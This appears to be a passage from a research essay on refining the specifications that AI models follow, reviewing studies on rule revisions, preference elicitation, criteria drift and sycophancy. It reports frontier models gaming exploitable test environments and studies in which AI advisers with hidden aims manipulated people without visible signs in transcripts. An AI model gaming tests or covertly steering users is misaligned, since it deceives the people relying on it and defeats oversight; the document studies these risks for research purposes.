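Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that every frontier model they tested gamed at least sometimes in most of the environments. Grok 4 gamed most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. They also compared four pairs of open-weight models before and after reinforcement learning that trains them to reason. The gaming rate rose in every pair, by 32% to 170% of its earlier level. The average rise was 43% in the non-coding environments and 301% in the coding ones. Letting a model reason for longer raised the rate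 slightly overall, though not in every environment.

The researchers then explicitly told the models not to use the exploit. Gaming fell to almost nothing in the sales environment but fell much less in the coding environments with the faulty test. The researchers expect such instructions to work less well in practice, since a developer rarely knows every exploit in advance. Newer models have since overtaken the ones in the study, so anyone using these environments should measure the rates again.

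The sales environment already contains something like a first and a refined specification. The ordinary prompt makes the quota the top priority and asks the model to "avoid" discounts above 10% and sales of a product the company will soon discontinue. The strict prompt forbids both. It also bans recording unconfirmed sales or a colleague's sales, neither of which the ordinary prompt mentions. Gaming almost disappears under the strict prompt, so the models can evidently follow the better rules, and the weaker rules contributed a lot to their earlier failures.

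The customer service environment fits less well, although its setting is closer. The prompt tells the model to include the rating link, so a model that leaves it out has disobeyed a fairly clear instruction. A better specification might still help, but the reply is wrong under both versions, so it isn't a changed case. Researchers should check whether each bad reply they collect was already wrong under the first specification. None of the environments has a principal who reflects, since the researchers themselves decided what counted as unintended.

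### Where pairs of specifications come from

The easiest way to get a first and a refined specification is to start with a good one and damage it. Researchers could take the owner's month-old rules, delete the one about delivery dates and make the one about refunds vague. They then know exactly what is wrong, and they can make hundreds of pairs with whatever mix of defects they choose. But the better version came first and nobody learned anything, so the pairs test only the specification gap. The damage may also be easier to notice than a natural flaw, because a missing rule stands out in an otherwise thorough document. Damaged specifications are probably most useful for a pilot, to check whether the rest of the experiment works.

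The most direct way to test the idealization gap is to record real people before and after reflection, who might run a shop or draft requirements for a software product. This is slow, each person yields one pair of specifications, and some will finish with the rules they started with. The first specification also has to be sincere. Someone who knows the study is about changing one's mind may write carelessly or hedge every sentence. An unusually thin instruction is also a poor test, because almost any method will improve on it. The instruction should be one that a sensible person would have given an assistant on the first day.

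The remaining source is the rule documents that AI developers publish and revise. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier developers around the world have begun to publish them. OpenAI's Model Spec is the most convenient, because OpenAI dates its versions and describes the changes. It also consists largely of rules, and a judge can usually tell whether a reply breaks a rule. Mowshowitz contrasts it with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue. It is harder to tell which replies become unacceptable when a developer rewrites its description of good character.

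### One revision worked through

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that on 27 October 2025 the company added a section to the Model Spec called "Respect real-world ties". The section discourages language or behaviour that could contribute to a user's isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. OpenAI placed it at *root* level, so neither developers nor users can override it. The previous version of the Model Spec dates from 12 September 2025.

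In an invented case, a user writes that she would rather talk to the assistant than go to her sister's birthday dinner, and asks it to keep her company. One reply says that it is happy to stay all evening and that she can always count on it. Another is just as warm but asks about her sister and suggests going for an hour. Under the September text a judge could well accept both replies, since the request looks harmless. Under the October text the first reply probably fails. Researchers could produce such cases in quantity as follows:

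1. Write or generate conversations about loneliness, closeness and relationship advice, along with others that have nothing to do with the new section.
2. Collect several different replies to each.
3. Ask judges to mark every reply under one of the two texts, without telling them which is newer.
4. Keep the replies whose verdicts differ as changed cases, and a sample of the others for comparison.

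The October release also expanded the guidance on delusions and mania and clarified when a model may treat tool output as having authority. To isolate the effect of one change, researchers could insert only the new section into the September text.

A large change in a specification's wording may affect few cases. In October 2026 OpenAI moved its rule about controlling and communicating side effects from root to user level, so that a user can explicitly override it. The change might matter, for example, when a user tells an agent to free up disk space and not to worry about side effects. Mowshowitz dislikes the change, but reports an assessment by Opus, one of Anthropic's models, that it made no functional difference, given what users could already do. Judging replies under both versions would be a better way to find out than comparing the wording of the two versions.

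A more serious difficulty is that a new version need not reflect a better understanding. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists what usually leads to revisions: public feedback, problems found in testing, changes in policy, and new capabilities or products. Feedback and testing can teach a developer that its old text did not capture what it wanted. A change of policy is more like a new consumer law that forces the shop owner to alter her refund rules, which doesn't show that she had misunderstood anything. OpenAI gives its rules for users under 18 as an example of a change that follows from new capabilities and products. "Respect real-world ties" seems more like an addition that filled a gap in the old text, but the release notes explain only its aim, not what prompted it.

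Other people don't always think later versions are better, either. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI was wrong to drop separate sections on loving humanity and being curious, which the company regarded as style guidance. That OpenAI published the new text is good evidence that it now prefers it, but Michael's standard also requires the principal to look back and find that the earlier statement missed what they wanted.

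Published revisions can also end up in a model's training data. A model trained after October 2025 may have seen the new section, so it could appear to predict a change that was in its training data. Researchers need to pair each revision with a model whose training data ends before the revision was published. Private specifications from real people mostly avoid this problem.

### Finding the cases that will change

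Most ordinary requests will get the same verdict under both specifications. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, developed a way to search for places where a specification gives poor guidance. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models express in real conversations. For each pair, a model wrote a request that put the two values in conflict, then variants in which the user leaned towards one of them. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios, and they kept about 300,000 that were sufficiently different from each other.

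Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each request. A further model scored every answer from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it), for both values. Disagreement among a set of models M on a request x is then

D(x, M) = max over v ∈ {v₁, v₂} of SD({rᵢᵛ : i ∈ M})

where v₁ and v₂ are the two values, rᵢᵛ is model i's score for value v and SD is the standard deviation. At least two models differed significantly in over 220,000 scenarios, and in more than 70,000 most of the models diverged substantially.

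Zhang and colleagues then checked whether disagreement is a sign of faults in the specification. They had three models judge the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec of the time. The judges found a problem with all five answers in 0.7% of the scenarios where the five models disagreed least, and in 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. When very different answers all fail, the specification may allow no acceptable answer, and the examples they read support this. In some, the rules contradicted each other. For a risky request with a possible research use, for example, refusing breaks the rule to assume good intentions, and helping breaks a safety rule. In others, a term was too vague, such as "objective point of view" when a company asks whether to charge poorer regions less.

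They also found places where the text was not detailed enough. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build tools for self-defence, every model refused to explain how to make a firearm. Some offered safer alternatives and others offered nothing, but all the answers passed.

Such scenarios are good places to look for changed cases, because a developer revising a text has the most to settle where it is contradictory, vague or incomplete. Researchers could use the same method on a small scale for the shop. They would give the one-line instruction to several models, run a few thousand complaints through them, and send the owner the complaints on which the models disagree.

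Searching for disagreement can miss cases where every model takes an action the owner will later regret. On the first day, for example, they might all give the loud customer a refund because the instruction clearly favours it. Disagreement therefore finds omissions and vague wording much more readily than confident mistakes, where the idealization gap does the most damage. Any test set also needs a random sample of ordinary cases.

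The judges are a further source of error. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of answers, and agreement among all three, corrected for chance, was 0.42, where 1 is perfect. A verdict can therefore change between two texts that do not differ on the point being judged. Researchers can estimate how often this happens by having the same answer judged twice under the same text, and they can count a verdict as changed only when several judges agree. In a blog summary of the work, Zhang and colleagues add that they measured disagreement mostly with Claude models, and that models may differ for reasons unrelated to any specification, such as their training data.

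### One principal or many

With a single shop owner, it is fairly clear what "better by her own lights" means. But one person's month of reflection can't show whether another owner would have reached different conclusions. It is better to recruit many principals and keep them separate, so that each writes a first specification, reflects, and judges the assistant by their own refined one.

If all the owners ran the same simulated shop, researchers could compare their verdicts on identical complaints, but the owners would have no real money at stake. Owners who work with their own complaints will care more about the answers, though their results will be harder to compare. New owners should show a larger idealization gap than experienced ones, because someone who has handled refunds for ten years has probably settled most of the questions that a new owner hasn't faced yet.

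The principal can also be a group. OpenAI says that dozens of people have contributed text to the Model Spec, that staff from many departments approve the final version, and that it also gathers views from the public. It reports that real consensus is often possible once people write down the trade-offs precisely. Still, a group's specification can change because a different faction prevailed or somebody left, even if no member changed their mind. If the owner had a business partner, researchers would want each partner's verdict before and after reflection, as well as their joint rules, to tell whether the partners had learned something or only compromised.

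## Helping the principal reach a better specification

In Michael's proposal, a second AI helps the principal improve on the first specification, but he does not describe how. For the shop owner, the second AI has to bring up things she hasn't considered, such as what happens to customers who complain politely. It also has to help her turn vague wishes, such as "Be fair about refunds", into statements that are easier to test, such as "Customers with the same fault and the same proof get the same offer, however angrily they write." Researchers can test the second statement by sending the assistant a polite and an angry version of one complaint.

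She must also be able to reject the AI's suggestions, because AI models can write criteria that look sensible but are wrong. *RubricBench* (2026) reports a test in which two experienced annotators chose the better of two answers in 100 cases. They were right 92% of the time with scoring rubrics written by people, but 61% of the time with rubrics written by Google's Gemini. Gemini's own accuracy fell close to the level of guessing, from 83% to 54%.

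Clearer wording does not fix a wrong criterion. In an experiment in *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), an AI model split scoring rubrics into 75 smaller criteria and clarified some of the wording without seeing any human verdicts. AI judges then agreed more with each other, but no more with people than before. The model also matched none of the 75 to a program that could check it automatically. A testable rule for the shop will therefore usually be one that a careful reader, rather than a program, can apply, and its wording has to be tested against the owner's verdicts.

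### A tree of small decisions

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* describes a detailed procedure for getting a specification out of someone who cannot write one. Zhou and colleagues wanted people without technical training to be able to commission a professional website. The user starts with a short request, such as one for a Spanish-language news site aimed at readers in Peru. The procedure turns this into a product requirements document, which sets out what the site must do before anyone builds it. The researchers mainly scored this document rather than a finished site, because programming errors could hide whether the requirements were right.

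An AI model first turns the request into a tree with five main branches: product overview, core functions, non-functional requirements (such as speed and security), business rules and user experience. Each branch divides into smaller topics. The model then repeats four steps:

1. It picks the next open topic and asks closed questions about it. The user selects or ranks options and says how confident they are, from 0 to 1.
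2. If the user answers "don't care", the model skips the point or tries another angle. If they answer "don't know", it explains the question in simpler terms.
3. It summarises what the user wants on this topic and adds the summary to a running record.
4. It uses the record to add, remove or change the remaining topics.

In the news example, the user ranked professionals first among possible readers and chose data-driven journalism as the main investment. The model then deleted a later topic on market analysis. When no topics remain, a model writes the document from the record.

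To score a document D, the researchers split the user's true intent into a set R of separate requirements and counted how many the document met:

Alignment score = (1/|R|) Σ 1[rᵢ is satisfied in D]

The bracket equals 1 if the document satisfies requirement rᵢ and 0 otherwise, so a score of 0.67 means the document met about two thirds of the requirements.

The 37 test cases came from real websites. For each site, an AI model wrote a requirements document from the site's components and public information, and this document served as the user's true intent. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, played the user and answered questions according to the document. Zhou and colleagues compared the tree with ordinary free-form dialogue and with AI coding tools that asked no questions.

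| Model that wrote the document | Coding tool, no dialogue | Free-form dialogue | Tree of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The paper's headline improvement of 54% compares the tree with free-form dialogue for Gemini, but free-form dialogue made Gemini's documents worse than no dialogue. The tree's gain over the coding tool was 19% for Gemini, about 4% for Claude and 39% for GPT-5. Free-form dialogue lowered the score for two of the three models, so just having an AI chat to the owner about her rules may not help.

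The closed questions and the tree both seem to help. With GPT-5, closed questions without the tree improved the core functions branch by 4.7% over free-form dialogue. A version with the tree, which a smaller model kept up to date, gained 11.7%.

The advantage carried over to finished websites. Claude Opus 4.5 built sites from the documents, and an AI judge gave the tree's sites 0.656, against 0.338 for sites from documents written without dialogue. Human judges scored only the sites that could be deployed. They also preferred the tree's sites to the baseline sites, which they scored at 0.453.

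Real users played a small part. One non-expert worked through 10 cases with GPT-5, and the score rose as that person answered more questions. To check the simulated user, human annotators also answered 272 of the questions it would have faced. They agreed with each other 72% of the time and with the simulated user 68% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a model to ask better questions. The simplest reward penalised it for each "don't care":

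User reward = −(number of "don't care" answers) / (number of turns)

This raised the average alignment score from 0.527 to 0.536 in the training set-up, and from 0.616 to 0.629 when GPT-5 filled the other roles. Adding rewards for matching the true intent brought the scores to 0.559 and 0.659. The trained model also needed fewer questions.

Both kinds of reward would need changing to suit specification sandwiching. Rewarding a match with the true intent would require the owner's refined specification before she has one. Penalising "don't care" answers teaches the model to ask about things she already cares about. It could therefore discourage a question about polite customers, to which she might well have answered "don't care" on the first day.

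The bigger limitation is that the intent was fixed beforehand. The simulated user had the whole document from the start, and the one real user also worked from given requirements, so neither could discover that the requirements were a mistake. The results show that the tree can narrow the specification gap, but not whether it can narrow the idealization gap. Zhou and colleagues also warn that the running record may amplify an early misunderstanding and lead to the wrong objective.

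### Dialogue that can change the person's mind

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, designed a dialogue that lets people revise their views. In their first study, 21 people decided what counted as "respectful" in a small farming game, where one agent picks apples and can wander into other agents' orchards. In the second, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do when every option could harm someone.

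The dialogue has two loops. In the first, software groups examples of the AI's behaviour by similarity and shows the person a typical example from each group. The person says what is right or wrong with each. A language model then guesses which features the person is relying on and suggests others they might consider, and the person explains why each feature does or does not matter. If this changes their view, they go through the examples again.

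Once the person's view is stable, the second loop begins. The model predicts how they would judge new examples and asks about the one where its uncertainty U is highest:

U = 1 − |p(acceptable) − p(unacceptable)|

The loop ends when the highest U falls below a set threshold. In the studies, Blair and colleagues allowed at most one pass through each loop to save time.

Each participant then labelled 50 scenarios, and a language model used the dialogue to predict their labels on scenarios it had not seen. In the farming study it reached a balanced accuracy (which gives both kinds of label equal weight) of 68%, compared with 59% for a version without reflective dialogue. In the driving study it reached 65% accuracy, compared with 53%, but with only nine participants the confidence interval for the gain ran from 4 to 27 percentage points. The model was GPT-3.5, so a current model might do better.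 In the driving study, however, small neural networks trained on 30 of each person's labels were more accurate than the dialogue-based model, reaching 79%.

This is closer to specification sandwiching than Zhou and colleagues' experiment, because the standard is the participant's own judgement after the dialogue. In interviews, several participants said that difficult examples or suggested features had changed their idea of respect, while others kept their original view. But nobody labelled scenarios before the dialogue, so the gain has two possible explanations. The dialogue may have helped people explain what they already thought, or it may have given them new views, which the model could predict easily because it had suggested them. First-day ratings would help tell these explanations apart.

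### Drafts and test runs

Asking someone what they want doesn't help much if they don't know yet. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an essay with "a unique tone" but cannot say what kind. One draft is too intimate and the next too distant. The user realises only after several attempts that they want something personal but emotionally restrained.

Kim and colleagues describe this process as a growing set of wants. Let Iₜ be what the user knows they want at turn t, and R(Iₜ) the more specific wants they would recognise if they came up. Then

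Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ ∪ {wants in R(Iₜ) that the assistant's reply asks about or satisfies}

For example, someone who asks for a poem about an animal may realise only after seeing a draft about a dog that they want the poem to be about a pet, so they could not have asked for that at the start.

The researchers trained models with a simulated user that behaves this way, and rewarded replies for each new want they brought out. In creative writing, the best trained version of Qwen3-8B scored 45.2% on discovering wants, compared with 39.0% for the same model when it was only instructed to help the user explore. In technical writing, training gave a Llama model no advantage. In a drawing task, the instruction alone lowered Llama's score from 45.6% to 40.0%, because the model mostly asked clarifying questions that the simulated user could not answer.

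Then 75 real people wrote a story, poem or essay with one of three assistants. Among those who used the trained model, 84% rated the conversation 8 out of 10 or higher, compared with 80% for the untrained model and 72% for the one with the instruction. If the three groups were the same size, the difference between 84% and 80% is one person. This is weak evidence for the training method, and we can learn little from it about the value of drafts, since all three assistants could provide them.

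In this model, people add wants but never drop one. Kim and colleagues checked this assumption and found a genuine reversal in only 4 of the 75 conversations. But the sessions averaged about 15 minutes, and nobody had to live with the result. The owner did reverse her position on refunds, because she saw the consequences. Drafts will probably help her more with questions she hasn't settled, such as how to treat a customer of ten years, than with a policy she is already confident about.

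A test run could show her some of those consequences. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals to describe a long project for a human colleague and for an AI. The descriptions averaged 175 words for the colleague and 346 for the AI, largely because participants did not trust the AI to infer what they meant. Petridis and colleagues suggest that an AI should show people rough drafts and run a miniature version of the whole project before the full one, so that people can recognise problems instead of imagining them. The researchers have not yet built or tested either idea.

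Researchers could apply the draft rules to a month of the shop's old complaints and compare the refunds that polite and angry customers receive. This might show the owner in an hour what she would otherwise take a month to notice.

### Criteria that change during grading

People also change their criteria as they grade an AI's work. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) called this *criteria drift*. They watched nine industry practitioners use a tool called EvalGen to grade AI-generated lists of well-known people and things mentioned in tweets. In EvalGen, a language model suggests criteria while the user marks outputs as good or bad, and the user can edit, delete or add criteria.

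Some participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output. They also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two at first rejected any list that contained something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to require only that most entries were proper nouns. Five of the nine participants both added and reinterpreted criteria. One participant who had started with the suggested criteria said the tool should make everyone look at 20 or more examples first.

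Eight of the nine were pleasantly surprised by the suggestions, but control over them also mattered. In a separate test on product descriptions, the researchers chose the criteria themselves, and EvalGen built four automatic checks from them that caught 73% of the bad outputs. A fully automatic system produced nine checks and caught 49%, with the same rate of false alarms. In a second test, on medical transcripts, both systems caught 33%, but EvalGen used fewer checks.

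Criteria drift is not always an improvement. The two participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have realised it was too strict, or they may just have got used to what the model produced. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found a similar pattern when experts, lay users and AI models wrote criteria before and after seeing outputs. The three groups' criteria began to converge afterwards, often on features the outputs happened to contain. For instance, experts who had first stressed clinical or instructional precision added encouragement as a criterion after reading encouraging replies.

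If the owner sees replies from only one assistant, her refined specification may end up describing that assistant. She should therefore write down her criteria before she sees any replies, and then look at replies from several models.

### When the principal is a group

If the owner has a business partner, or the principal is a whole population, someone has to combine what different people have learned. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) developed a method called *moral graph elicitation* and tried it with 500 Americans, chosen to be representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three difficult requests to a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion.

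GPT-4 interviewed participants about what they would pay attention to when responding. If someone answered with a slogan, it asked about choices they had made in their own life. It then summarised the answer on a *values card*, which the participant could edit until satisfied. The researchers report that 97% of participants got as far as receiving a card.

Participants then read stories, also written by GPT-4, about a person who moves from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. "Wiser" meant that the new value clarified what was important about the old one, or balanced it with other important values. If a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one for that kind of situation. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm first developed for ranking web pages,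 which counts both direct support and indirect support through other values.

This definition of "wiser" could also help with a single principal. Researchers can ask the owner whether her new refund rule preserves what mattered to her about the old one. Her answer gives them another way to tell whether she learned something or changed her values.

Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their value's final position in the graph was fair. These figures show that people accepted the process, but not that the higher-ranked values were better. Klingefjord and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to write stories that made each change look like a gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the votes. A useful control would show other participants a story in which someone makes the opposite change. A moral graph could help the shop's partners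 agree on joint rules.

### A protocol for the shop owner

Researchers can combine these methods into a protocol for the shop owner, though nobody seems to have tested the combination. The AI that guides her can also steer her when it raises new considerations, so it should be separate from the assistant under test, and researchers should keep the full transcript.

1. Researchers save the first specification and set aside the complaints for the final test. Without help, the owner then adds anything she already knows is missing. This separates what she forgot to write down from what she learns later.
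2. She marks replies to about 20 complaints as acceptable or not, and says why. The replies come from several unnamed models. Researchers choose how many of the complaints are typical and how many are ones on which models disagree.
3. The guide says which considerations she seems to be relying on and suggests a few others. She can accept, edit or reject each one. If she doesn't know, the guide shows her two contrasting replies. If she doesn't care, it drops the point but returns to it once with a concrete case, in case she has not yet seen why it matters.
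4. The guide asks closed questions about the topics that remain, such as discounts or when to involve a person. Every question includes "none of these", so that its list of options does not limit her.
5. She and the guide write each rule so that somebody else could apply it. Two other people then apply the rules to replies she has already judged. If they disagree with each other, the wording is probably unclear. If they agree with each other but not with her, the rule is clear but does not say what she wants. She can rewrite it or decide that a person should handle such cases.
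6. Researchers run a month of old complaints through the draft rules. The owner looks at individual replies and at the totals, including what the refunds cost and who received them. If she wants to change a rule, she returns to step 3 for that topic.

It is less clear when she should stop. Blair and colleagues' threshold depends on the model's confidence, which could be high even if nobody has raised an important topic. A more practical rule would be to give her new complaints in batches of ten. She would stop when two batches in a row produce no new or changed rules and the written rules match her verdicts in at least 18 of the 20 cases. These numbers are a starting point, and a pilot could adjust them.

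The principal also needs a time limit, because Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely. Several short sessions over two or three weeks are probably better than one long one, since she can see how real complaints turn out between sessions. If she runs out of time, she lists the rules she is still unsure about. Researchers then report the cases those rules affect separately and ask her about them again later.

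## Checking that the principal was informed and not steered

The guide that helps the shop owner write her rules can pull them towards what the assistant already does. Suppose the assistant tends to offer unhappy customers a voucher before it mentions a refund. The guide runs on the same model, so when the owner wonders what a fair reply looks like, it suggests offering a voucher first. She likes the idea and makes it a rule. Later she approves the assistant's replies because they follow that rule. Her approval is sincere and nobody set out to mislead her, but the assistant passed because the guide led her to write a rule that matched its existing habit.

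### An adviser with a hidden aim

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, randomly assigned 233 people to one of three AI advisers, all built on GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken. About half the participants chose what to buy, such as a fitness tracker, and the others decided how to handle emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Every situation was hypothetical and had four options, one designed by the researchers to be the best and three that were harmful in different ways. Participants rated the options on a ten-point scale, talked to the adviser for at least ten turns, and then rated them again.

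The neutral adviser had instructions to serve the user. The second adviser had a hidden aim. It earned 100 points for moving the person to one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options and none for the best option. The third had the same aim and a list of psychological tactics, such as flattery and false urgency.

| Decision and adviser | Average rating of the option the manipulative advisers pushed | Average rating of the best option | Decisions that shifted to a harmful option |
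|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase, neutral | 5.53 → 5.74 | 6.22 → 7.22 | 28.3% |
| Purchase, hidden aim | 5.54 → 7.04 | 6.41 → 5.81 | 61.4% |
| Purchase, hidden aim and tactics | 5.89 → 7.55 | 6.49 → 5.15 | 59.6% |
| Emotional, neutral | 6.11 → 5.82 | 7.22 → 8.25 | 12.8% |
| Emotional, hidden aim | 5.75 → 7.19 | 6.88 → 6.71 | 42.3% |
| Emotional, hidden aim and tactics | 5.99 → 6.61 | 7.39 → 7.11 | 41.5% |

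Giving the adviser a list of tactics made little difference to people's decisions, so giving it a hidden aim was enough to sway them. Participants also gave the three advisers similar scores for soundness, informativeness and how personal the advice felt. None of the differences in these scores was statistically significant, but with about 40 people per group, the study could have missed a difference of nearly a point.

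Some participants became suspicious. Among those making purchases, 29% of people whose adviser had both a hidden aim and tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% of those whose adviser had only the hidden aim and none of those with a neutral adviser. For emotional decisions, the figures were 10%, 8% and 3%. Even so, at least three quarters of every group called their adviser helpful.

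The participants had nothing at stake, and an owner would probably defend her own money harder than an imaginary budget. But Sabour and colleagues had decided beforehand which option was best, so they could call a shift harmful. Anyone studying refund rules is at a large disadvantage, because they have no predetermined best option for judging an owner's change of mind about vouchers.

### Trust that comes from taking part

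The owner may also trust the refined specification too much because she helps to write it. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, worked with 12 people to build AI agents that would represent their preferences about household energy. Each participant filled in a survey, and a model used it to write a description of them. In an interview of about an hour, they corrected the description, responded to three test scenarios and compared their answers with the agent's. If the answers differed badly, the description was updated with what they had said and the test was run again.

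Ten of the 12 participants later strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. But when Fell put new scenarios to the participants and their agents separately, the match ranged from full agreement on direction to almost none. The agents' answers resembled each other much more than the people's did, and the agents never chose "neither". One scenario proposed slower charging for electric cars when little renewable power was available. Whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides on it, the agent was the one in favour.

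Some participants moved towards their agent's view. One had supported making a discounted tariff for poorer households depend on the time of day, partly because it might discourage people from sitting in front of the television. The agent pointed out that some households would struggle to shift their use to other times. The participant then said the agent had "very, very cleverly captured everything that I would want".

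That could be learning, since the agent had raised a real difficulty, or a wish to look considerate. Fell suggests other reasons for the high trust: people saw only a few tests, which mostly ended well, they tend to accept flattering general descriptions as personal, and they like things they helped to make. He calls the combination an "overtrust engine". The study had no group that received a ready-made agent, so it cannot show that taking part caused the trust. It does show that a person can be satisfied with a statement of their preferences that predicts their next answers poorly, and that individual participants may not notice a lean in one direction that is obvious to someone who compares all 12.

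### Flattery pulls the other way

A guide can also fail through sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with users when they shouldn't. A sycophantic guide would encourage the owner to keep her first-day refund policy and feel surer of it.

People tend to reward sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than other answers. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the AI might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases were rare, and the most common type appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more approval than average. Researchers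 who choose the guide that owners like best may therefore choose one that flatters the owners.

A flattering guide can steer a person without saying anything false, by choosing which examples the person sees. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) tested this with people trying to discover a rule behind number sequences. People who saw random examples that fitted the rule found it 29.5% of the time, nearly five times as often as those who used an ordinary chatbot. The ordinary chatbot had the same effect as one instructed to supply confirming examples. So the owner should also see a random sample of her complaints, alongside any the guide selects.

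The best evidence that talking to a sycophantic AI need not entrench people's leanings comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). In the study, 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included investing, sharing money and forecasting. They said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to an AI before deciding. The AI was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations compared with the group that had no AI. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% had expected the gap to grow. With an even more sycophantic version the effect was weaker, but people still ended up no further apart than those without an AI.

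Conlon and Schwardmann think people extract the information and discount the flattery. Accuracy improved on the questions with a right answer, which supports their view. The result is harder to interpret for questions of preference. If 100 shop owners end up with more similar rules after talking to a guide, they may have learned the same facts, or the guide may have steered them towards its own preferences.

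The wording of AI-drafted rules can also steer the owner. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 1,501 people write paragraphs about political questions and then edit an AI's version until it reflected their opinion. Participants changed the AI's text only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own 63% of the time, most often because they thought it expressed their opinion better. Readers who did not know which paragraphs came from the AI judged the writers to be more extreme and more confident when reading the AI versions. So an owner who says a drafted rule is exactly what she meant may have approved something stronger than she meant. She can guard against this by writing her own version of each rule before she sees the AI's.

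### What each check can catch

Reading the guide's transcripts can expose false claims, but it is a poor way to measure influence. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In two conditions the model had a covert goal, with instructions to use manipulative tactics in the first and not to deceive in the second. On public policy, 30.3% of its replies contained manipulative cues in the first condition and 8.8% in the second, but the two did not differ significantly in how much they influenced people. A guide can apparently shift someone a long way by choosing which true things to say, without leaving signs of manipulation in the transcript.

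Researchers therefore need experimental checks as well. Most of the six below have some precedent, but nobody seems to have applied them to a person's refined specification.

Researchers randomly assign some owners to reflect with the same records and time but without an AI guide. Conlon and Schwardmann included a group with no AI, and Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group printed-style information cards. Sabour and colleagues had neither kind of comparison group, so we can't tell how many of the harmful shifts under their neutral adviser would have happened without it.

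Suppose guided owners approve 80% of the assistant's replies and unguided owners approve 68%. The guide then accounts for about 12 points, which could come from steering or from useful help. If both groups also judge an unrelated assistant and their approval rates differ by only 2 points, the guide has probably moved the rules towards the habits of the assistant under test. But the tested assistant may instead be better at something the guide rightly taught owners to value. The comparison also gives only an average, so it cannot identify which owners the guide steered.

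The study can use guides from two developers, either with different owners or with the same one. A rule that appears under only one guide is suspect. Michael reports that judges who had not read the short story being debated did better with two opposing debaters than with a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. But he relies on the second debater to expose the first one's tricks, and two guides with the same bias will not do that. In Röttger and colleagues' study, models from three companies distorted people's writing in the same direction on nearly every measure. An experienced shopkeeper would be a more independent second adviser than another chatbot, though a less consistent one.

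**The guide should never see the assistant's replies.** Otherwise, the guide could fit the rules to particular replies. In ordinary sandwiching, experts stay out until the end, but applying that rule to a guide is an inference. The owner should not see the replies during reflection either, because seeing another party's answer can be enough to change a judgement. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a group of faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI's answer. When the AI's answer differed from theirs, they switched about a third of the time.

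Keeping the replies secret does not protect against habits that the guide and the assistant share. Once the reflection is over, researchers can measure this overlap by asking the guide to answer the test complaints itself and counting how often it does what the assistant did. If the two nearly always agree, a guide from another model family would be safer.

Researchers can test how easily the reference moves by deliberately trying to steer the owners with biased guides. One group's guide quietly favours generous refunds, another's favours strict ones, and the researchers compare the groups' final rules. The method has a good precedent in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023). Some of the study's 1,506 participants used a writing assistant that argued for or against social media, and it shifted the opinions they gave in a survey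 afterwards. Researchers could also add a flattering guide and one that challenges the owner, as *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) did in some of its studies.

A large difference would mean that the rest of the procedure could not have stopped the ordinary guide from steering owners, but it would not prove that the guide did so. A small difference is reassuring only about guides of similar skill, so researchers would have to repeat the test with each more persuasive model. They can also use the biased groups to test the other checks. If people who review the transcripts cannot tell which guide had a hidden aim, their approval of the ordinary transcripts is weak evidence that the ordinary guide did not steer anyone. Owners in the biased groups should work on a simulated shop, and researchers should tell them about the hidden aim afterwards.

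At the end, the owner receives each old rule beside the new one, with the passage where it changed, who suggested the change, and the facts that supported it. She can then reject any rule she does not recognise as hers, and someone else can check the facts.

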